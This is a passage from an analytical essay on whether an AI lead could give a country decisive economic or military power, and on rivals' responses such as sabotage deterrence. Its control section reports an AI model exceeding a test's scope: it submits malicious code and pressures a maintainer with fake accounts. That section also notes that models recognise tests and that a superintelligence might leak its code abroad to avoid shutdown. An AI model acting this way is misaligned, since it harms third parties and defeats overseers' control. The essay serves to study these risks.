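Forethought points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by a similar factor, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 70 percent of world output. But Britain started from a tiny share and still had only about 9 percent in 1870, by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates. Its rise is therefore weak evidence that a very large economy could grow as much relative to the rest. An alliance could more plausibly outgrow the rest of the world, since the United States and its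 allies already produce more than half of world output.

Such a lead could still be temporary. Once the leader had discovered most of what there is to discover, its growth would slow and others would catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. This would help most if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. If countries claimed resources in proportion to their output, the leader would keep its existing share but not increase it.

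Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of factories and equipment and had nine months before competitors caught up. To exceed the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns, it would have to double its factories and equipment every month. At one doubling a year, it would finish with only about $1.7 trillion. Forethought thinks the company is unlikely to succeed but calls its success "strikingly plausible", and has since raised its estimate because an intelligence explosion might come first and speed up construction. The company would also have to keep its government from intervening at any point in the nine months.

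### Whether research keeps paying off

A software intelligence explosion needs research to keep producing large improvements. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Chip makers doubled the capacity of their hardware about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so they needed far more people and money. Thorstad also warns against assuming that accelerating growth will continue. A 1960 model of world population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.

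The chip example also supports the other side, because progress continued for four decades while the industry kept adding researchers, and AI could add them much faster. Whether that would be enough depends on two numbers in a standard economic model, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) applies to AI. The first, λ, measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number multiplies the pace of progress by 2 to the power λ, which is less than two if they duplicate one another's work. The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of the technology divides its growth rate by 2 to the power β.

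When AI does the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run. Each doubling therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before. If β is 0.8 instead, each takes about 15 percent longer and there is no explosion.

Researchers don't know these numbers precisely enough to tell which case applies. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote in reply to sceptics, uses an estimate for software that solves a common type of optimisation problem. Its 90 percent range for λ divided by β is 0.82 to 2.42, where anything above 1 means acceleration. One reader objected that a thousand copies of the same researcher would share her blind spots, so extra copies would soon add little. An author replied that copies could retrain and develop their own ideas,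 whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the related problem that a larger staff cannot run two experiments at once if one depends on the result of the other.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about acceleration because they include contributions from other industries. Better software speeds up research on chips and other technology, and higher output pays for more research. When they simulate fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of tasks in other sectors, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. They base the simulation on recent AI trends, so the result depends on those trends continuing.

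Ord doubts that growth would become infinite, but still sees a danger. In many growth models, improvement is continuous, whereas a real AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If computing speed doubled in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, it would double infinitely many times within four years. But if no doubling could take less than three months, speed would double only five times in those four years, a 32-fold increase, and then increase 16-fold each year.

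This distinction hardly matters to rivals. Ord points out that making AI research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year. A country six months behind would then be missing five years of progress at the old pace. Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration do not rule out a speed-up of this size. But Ord also lists reasons why progress might stop early, such as a lack of suitable training data, and a country that was behind could then catch up while the leader was stalled.

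### Bottlenecks, foreign suppliers and slow adoption

Better software would not by itself produce more steel or electricity, and some physical work may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers, because everyone could move to the remaining tasks. This assumes they could all learn them. Binder also finds that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would hardly slow growth. Cheap oil would run out, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would push the doubling time towards two years.

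However, a cheap input can still be essential. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electric motor magnets, among other things. Within weeks China and the United States agreed a trade truce in which the United States reduced some tariffs. A country planning to build millions of robots would be very vulnerable to losing its supply of these metals.

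Chips are a harder problem, since no country makes them alone. The most advanced factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which would take years to reproduce. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share and could then pull away, so it might threaten to end trade to get better terms. But this assumes that every country would lose the same share of its output. A leader that lost its chip supply would lose the source of its advantage, while a less automated country might lose less. Forethought considers a gradual separation more plausible, and that would give other countries time to prepare.

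Trade would spread the technology as well as the gains. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, and German workers would use the AI to learn how to build better robots in German factories. If several AI companies offered similar services, competition would keep prices low and much of the profit would go to the Germans. The next generation of robots would then also come from Germany. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen elsewhere too.

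To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make the United States richer. Companies would lobby against the restrictions, and many voters would dislike shutting out friendly democracies. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power might do it anyway, or that an American-led alliance might exclude authoritarian states for security reasons. Members of such an alliance would have to worry that they would be excluded next. If 51 of 100 equal members could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold them together, but countries have broken alliances when much less was at stake.

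Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI and still come to dominate industry. A government that can order land cleared and consumption cut may build factories faster than one that has to persuade voters. China already accounts for more than a quarter of world manufacturing.

Adoption might be slow even without political resistance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology widely, not necessarily the ones that pioneered it. In interviews by Pruet and colleagues, national security officials often described adoption as decisive. Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with a jaw wired shut. Those who expect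 fast adoption point to ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months.

Binder dismisses slow adoption as a "rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when asking whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but not when asking who will lead it. A country with a two-year lead in AI would have no economic lead if it took two years longer than its rival to put robots into factories.

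### Growth and investment in 2026

Software is the best place to look for early signs of explosive growth, because it needs no new factories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

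Output of finished products has increased much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The smaller rise in releases is what one would expect if writing code took a little over a third of the work of a release and AI sped up only that part. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 percent, because people would still have to decide what the product should do and test it. AGI could take over those tasks too, so the finding is better evidence about today's tools than about the technology Binder has in mind.

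Investment is growing faster than output, and a few American companies account for much of it. According to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending this year. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. The planned spending equals a little over 2 percent of American output, though some of the money will go abroad. Xinhua reported in November that the chip designer Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in profit in a single quarter, but Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan to make most of its chips.

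Revenue from AI is still small compared with the American economy. Fortune reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss. At that rate, its annual revenue would equal about 0.2 percent of American output. The United States would have to add more than $9 trillion in output to grow by 30 percent in a year. A few more years of twelvefold growth in Anthropic's revenue would change this comparison completely. For now, the figures support the claim that the United States has concentrated the resources for an AI lead, but they do not show that its economy has begun to outgrow the others.

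### From wealth to power over others

A rich country gains power over others when they depend on something it can withhold. If foreign hospitals, factories and tax offices ran on American AI, Washington could threaten to switch it off. Other countries could not stockpile the service for an emergency, as they can with oil, because it runs in someone else's data centre. They could keep a copy of an open-weight model, which might be good enough for hospitals and tax offices but not for competing with the leader's industry.

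The leader could also refuse to sell other countries what they need to catch up, as the United States has done by restricting exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Forethought considers broader controls by the United States and its allies the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest. But the country that imposes such controls often depends on its targets too. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists electricity, water, data and skilled workers alongside chips as things a state can target to slow an adversary's progress, and notes that Iran has targeted data centres with drones. Each threat to cut off supplies also gives the other side a reason to find substitutes, so a leader benefits most from other countries' dependence if it seldom exploits it.

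Arms are a more direct route. Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon and would need few soldiers to use them, so even a state with a small population could become a great military power. How much this matters depends on the gap in output. If the leader produces four times as much as a rival and spends 3 percent of its output on arms, the rival can match it by spending 12 percent. The Soviet Union spent perhaps 15 percent in the 1980s, which left much less for its citizens. If the leader produced thirty times as much, the rival would have to spend 90 percent, which no country could sustain.

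A country with better weapons can conquer others without producing half the world's output. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, armed steamships helped Britain defeat China, whose economy was several times larger. Pruet and colleagues also mention quinine as an ordinary product that extended Europe's military reach, by protecting its troops from malaria. A country that leads in AI might therefore gain power over weaker countries long before it outgrew the rest of the world.

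Nuclear weapons, which China did not have in 1839, would help protect a country today from conquest by a much richer one, but not from losing its customers or its supply of chips.

Extreme growth could eventually weaken even that protection. Defending against a rival's missile might cost ten times as much as building it, but a country with a hundred times the rival's output could afford it. It would still need working defences and years to build them, during which the rival would see its position getting worse. Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. This is a large omission because governments that fear for their sovereignty may risk nuclear war to protect it, as Patell and Guest observe.

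## Whether a lead in AI would last and could be used

Most of the routes to domination take years. The surveillance network and missile defences Pimpale describes could take up to five years to build, and a country that tried to outgrow everyone else would need about as long, even at 30 percent growth. Yet America's lead over China in AI is probably less than a year. To gain decisive power from that lead, the United States would have to lengthen it or build weapons much faster than it does now, and its AI would have to follow orders.

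### How far behind the others are

Some analysts compare models by their test scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October. But scores bunch together as the best models approach full marks. If one model answers 97 questions in 100 correctly and another answers 94, they are only three points apart, but the second makes twice as many mistakes.

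Estimates in months are more useful for judging how long a leader has to act. One of Reuters' sources on the encryption discoveries mentioned a gap of only 90 days. In December the AI Security Institute found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on several hacking tests, which suggests a gap of about six months in that skill. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. It points to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers to copy some of its skill cheaply.

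All these estimates rely mainly on models that outsiders can test. Anthropic made its lattice discoveries with a model it had not released, so the American lead could be longer than estimated, unless Chinese companies are also withholding their best models.

A leader would have to stay ahead of many competitors at once. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. DeepSeek was little known before its success wiped $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares in early 2025. Holding back today's strongest Chinese company might therefore gain the United States little time.

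### What a few months are worth

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

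If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a developer with a lead of m months is ahead by a factor of 2^(m/3.6). The table compares this with progress at half the speed.

| Lead | Gap in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Gap, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 7 months | 3.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 9 months | 5.7-fold | 2.4-fold |

When the leading model can handle 27-hour tasks, a model three months behind can handle tasks of about 15 hours, and one seven months behind can handle tasks of about seven hours. A lead of the same number of months gives a larger advantage when progress is faster.

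The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but such an error would probably affect leader and follower alike. A more serious problem is that equal ratios between horizons don't represent equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

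Task length is also a poor measure of military power. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and no opponent is trying to make the model fail. A 50 percent success rate is useful to a programmer who can try again, but it is too low for a disarming strike. Models are also weaker where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Military power also depends on equipment such as ships, which does not increase in proportion to the amount of programming a model can do in one attempt.

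A small lead can still be decisive for a particular job. On the Zero Energy network, for example, the step from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next was decisive. Pruet and colleagues add that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so whoever first reaches the level needed for one job may also be first for many others.

### How others catch up

Even if nobody copied the leader, other countries could soon afford much of what it has. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs a government $1 billion this year would cost about $77 million next year and $6 million the year after.

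Falling costs do little to close the gap between the best models, because the leader's costs fall too and it can run 13 times as many copies of its model for the same money. They matter more for jobs that need only a fixed level of skill, such as finding the flaw in a particular cipher. Once a cheap model can do such a job, owning a better model adds little.

Competitors also make the same discoveries independently. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency secretly invented public-key cryptography before academics did. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the agency, devised the equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before academics published it. AI ideas have spread faster. In September 2024, OpenAI announced its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek released a comparable one about four months later. If AI can do science, a government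 might use it to reconstruct a rival's secret technology without spying.

Theft would be faster still, because a trained model is a set of files. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. But at METR's doubling time, a thief who could not improve the stolen model would be 3.8-fold behind again after seven months.

The thief would also need chips to run the stolen model. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, which would matter greatly if the copies were doing research. Limits on rivals' access to chips are therefore probably the best way to prolong a lead, but the United States has applied them inconsistently. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

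### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A lead of a few months would be much more valuable if AI had begun to accelerate AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment METR published in November of whether this was happening at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

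Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's evidence also points to faster research, though less directly. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person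 two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

The agents succeeded at 79 percent of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. They are also expensive. The heaviest users run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than measures such as code written and experiments run suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks and people still choose what to pursue.

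Google DeepMind's experience supports that caution. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an October report in which the company found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company credited its latest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. The News International reported that by late November one of the company's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The company may have changed its view or seen new results, but his interview is weaker evidence than the October measurements.

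The companies may also be measuring different things. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. A company could make rapid progress on such tasks without getting much better at choosing promising research directions.

Even a real doubling in speed would not show that an intelligence explosion has started. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI must supply more research labour, that labour must add to total research effort even if the number of chips stays fixed, and that effort must produce better AI. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second has held through a doubling in speed, which counts against the view that a shortage of computing for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra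 labour. The shortage could still slow progress later. The third link looks only slightly stronger than before. He concludes that acceleration has become more likely but "could go either way".

Acceleration also does not necessarily give the leader more time. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI doubles the pace of research. Six months later, the follower reaches the same point and speeds up too. By then the leader has made a year's progress at the old pace, so the gap in capability has doubled, but the follower is still six months behind. The leader would gain more months only if the follower lacked the chips or skills to speed up in the same way, or if the leader stopped it from doing so. The length of the lead in months matters because factories, tests and military training take time even when research is very fast.

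### Turning better AI into military force

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, though it had only about nine bombs in 1946 and some fifty in 1948. The monopoly let it deter the Soviet Union but not rule it. Despite this monopoly, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and in August 1949, helped by its spies, it tested a bomb of its own.

A new weapon normally goes through design, testing, budgeting and production before troops can train with it. Suppose this takes ten years, of which design takes three. If AI made design instantaneous, the weapon would still take seven years. To finish within a seven-month lead, a country would have to complete the whole process about 17 times faster.

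Armed forces are not organised to use a lead in AI. Pruet and colleagues warn that AI could produce discoveries that undermine current defences decades before today's weapons programmes are complete. One expert they interviewed thought the obstacle was a "visceral belief gap", not a lack of information, which fits Danzig's complaint that armed forces struggle to absorb AI. The retired general Jack Shanahan told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. A government might also need time to take charge of private companies' computing power, and Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long this would take in an emergency.

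The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AGI would bring easy victories even after an army had adopted it. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, which limits what intelligence can achieve. In rock-paper-scissors, even a genius wins only a third of the time against someone who chooses at random. The Allies could have cut off the German army attacking France in 1940 if they had recognised its plan sooner, though the plan looks brilliant in hindsight. Weisiger thinks AGI might find the best gamble available but would not remove the risk.

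Pruet and colleagues describe a kind of contest in which intelligence matters more. A supply route may look attractive for the next five decisions and prove disastrous at the sixth. A commander whose AI can plan six decisions ahead can set this trap for an opponent who can plan only five. Such a contest is closer to chess, where weaker players can't protect themselves by choosing moves at random. War has elements of both games, so Weisiger's argument implies that the leader's advantage is limited but still exists.

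Equipment also limits how much an army can gain from AGI. Weisiger observes that each advance in drones in Ukraine has led to countermeasures, from electronic jamming to simple netting. Both sides also destroy weapons so quickly that an army using AGI would need constant resupply. He expects the leader in AI to gain much more against a backward army than against a modern one that lacks AGI, partly because less advanced AI already provides many of the benefits of speed.

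A lead in AI also helps more in some kinds of fighting than in others. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) divides the question into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. In cyber operations the model is almost the weapon itself, so a lead of a few months could be useful immediately. Weisiger agrees that cyber operations are where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. Quantity depends on factories, so a country with the second-best AI but more manufacturing, such as China, could have the advantage there.

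Supporters of decisive advantage can reply that AI will speed up production and training as well as design. Binder's robots would build factories, and simulations could train soldiers and machines. Governments can also move much faster in an emergency. American shipyards took about eight months to build the first Liberty cargo ship in 1941, but by 1943 they built the average one in about six weeks. The quickest gains would come from new software for existing equipment, since an army with a million drones could improve them all overnight.

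This reply is strong for software and for simple goods that factories already know how to make, but weaker for anything that needs real-world testing. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic code in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after months of trials. A space-based missile defence would probably need longer, and its makers could not test it against the enemy's real missiles.

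### Owning AI without controlling it

A government might win the race to AGI, build the weapons and still be unable to use its advantage safely. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in such a race. Losing to a rival and causing a war are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third, losing control of the AI, is new because weapons such as tanks have no aims of their own. Developers train AI by rewarding results, and a system can learn to get the reward in ways they did not intend. They can see what it does in training but often not why, so it may behave differently than they expect when its situation changes. Tests may not reveal this, because leading models can often tell when they are being tested.

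AI systems already exceed their instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government test in which researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

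The testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not face the same risk. An armed force that wanted to use the model for hacking would probably switch off those safeguards too. It could then attack a neutral country without meaning to, or reveal its access to a rival's network at the wrong moment. When the AI Security Institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often. References to being tested also appeared more often in their output, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

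Companies' own assurances are limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in the previous rating (noted in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, ai.rud.is, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a fuller investigation might have been either more reassuring or less so.

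This finding is a serious problem for the idea of decisive advantage. If models are safe mainly because they can't do very much, they will become less safe as they approach the abilities that would let a state dominate its rivals. Evidence that today's models are under control therefore gives little reason to think a government could control a superintelligence.

Supporters can reply that a state does not need perfect control. Engineers could check an AI's design for an interceptor before building it, and have one AI look for faults in another's work. This seems reasonable for many tasks, but checking takes time. If checking a project takes people half as long as completing it does now, even instant AI work would only double their speed. People would also struggle to check designs they did not understand, and a disarming strike would give them no chance to correct a mistake.

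Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would do this, and say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. A pause would also use up much of the lead. If a country seven months ahead paused for four months of safety work while its rival kept going, its advantage in task length would fall from 3.8-fold to 1.8-fold. Officials would not know exactly how far behind the rival was, or whether four months was enough. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks and colleagues, who fear that officials in this position might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

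Losing control of the AI could also end the lead. Rendall and colleagues cite a scenario in which a superintelligence tries to avoid shutdown by sending copies of its code to foreign governments, with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. Keeping every foreign spy out of the data centre would not necessarily prevent this.

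## How rivals would respond to a lead

A government that falls behind in AI has to act on its best guess about whether its rival's lead is decisive, because if it waits to find out, it may be unable to resist. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could start a war in the same way, even if no such strike is possible.

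A frightened government could build more missiles, put its forces on higher alert, speed up its own AI programme or sabotage the leader's. It could also launch a preventive attack to stop the leader from becoming stronger. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might also enter a war expecting to win.

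### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could use this fear to create stability. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction.

According to one argument, a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals cannot trust a promise that neither will happen, so they would rather wreck the project than let it finish. If they can wreck it, a bid for monopoly will fail, and a state that knows this has little reason to try.

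The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil the training of its models. If that failed, the saboteurs could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down before the next.

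For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see the project and damage it, and both sides must understand what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the project is already exposed, because security at most AI companies is lax and the chips sit in data centres too large and hot to move underground easily. Protecting all this would take money and time away from the race. They propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, as a trigger. They also want governments to discuss their limits in advance and eventually to allow inspections.

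Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM is meant to stop a capability from being developed, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite older precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons, and American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb. These cases show that states can be tempted to attack a rival's programme, but they don't show that states usually do so.

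### Whether the threat would work

The trigger for an attack is the weakest part of the scheme. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development advances gradually, unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable. A state could automate its research a little at a time, without any single step seeming to justify an attack. Recent evidence supports this. OpenAI's agents finish some research tasks alone and fail at others. METR found much of the evidence about Anthropic's research ambiguous even with the company's cooperation, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less than METR did.

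David Abecassis makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis would set the threshold much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. This would delay some of AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

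Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has used one to shut down its power grid. This is a good answer to the complaint that the limits are vague, but it doesn't address whether rivals can see when someone crosses them, because a power grid shutdown would be obvious.

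The two sides also disagree about how fast an intelligence recursion would be. Abecassis worries that it could happen too fast for any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

Even a well-timed attack might only delay the project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if somebody corrupts the model, they can return to an earlier copy. Abecassis notes that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulation exercises he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them.

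In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even effective sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state that gives up its project suffers "essentially the same costs" as one whose project is sabotaged. If sabotage had a 90 percent chance of stopping a project for good, a state that continued would still have a 10 percent chance of gaining enormous power, while one that gave up would have none.

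Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less alarming methods of research. If it refused every request for talks, its rivals would also learn that its intentions were hostile. The state would also lose less by giving up automated AI research than by being attacked, since it could keep its data centres running for hospitals and businesses, whereas a missile would end both uses. But an attack that destroys more than the project is a punishment, and Abecassis warns that punishment is more likely to escalate.

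A rival might not dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that, under the American policy Hendrycks and Khoja cite, a Chinese cyberattack on data centres could risk nuclear retaliation. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination, which is uncertain and some way off. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also doubts that the threat of attack is credible, and proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead.

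*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient to attack, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Well-protected missiles made both sides safer during the Cold War, but protecting an AI project would not reassure a rival that feared what the project would produce.

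Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that much of this criticism applies to any race for superintelligence. Frightened states will spy on one another and consider sabotage whether or not the practice has a name, and they will be more likely to miscalculate if they have never discussed their limits. This is a strong argument for discussing limits, but a weaker one for leaving data centres exposed, which might tempt a rival to attack on poor evidence.

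### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that risking an attack to avoid coming second makes little sense on the assumptions of those who support a race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first holder a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If so, China and Russia have a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. They might use hacking or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would also want to keep the war limited.

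The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but the case for racing assumes that they do. It could try to keep the project secret, but something this large would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race. In that case the race would be close, and the United States might lose.

Winning would also be dangerous, because an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own country if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could use it against American democracy.

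Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also reject this model, illustrate it with a table of payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

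Now suppose that the risks of attack and loss of control reduce the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2. A state that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too. But if it holds back and the rival races, it gets 0, so it should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will do the same. The numbers are illustrative, but the need for such confidence shows why verification matters so much to Katzke and Futerman.

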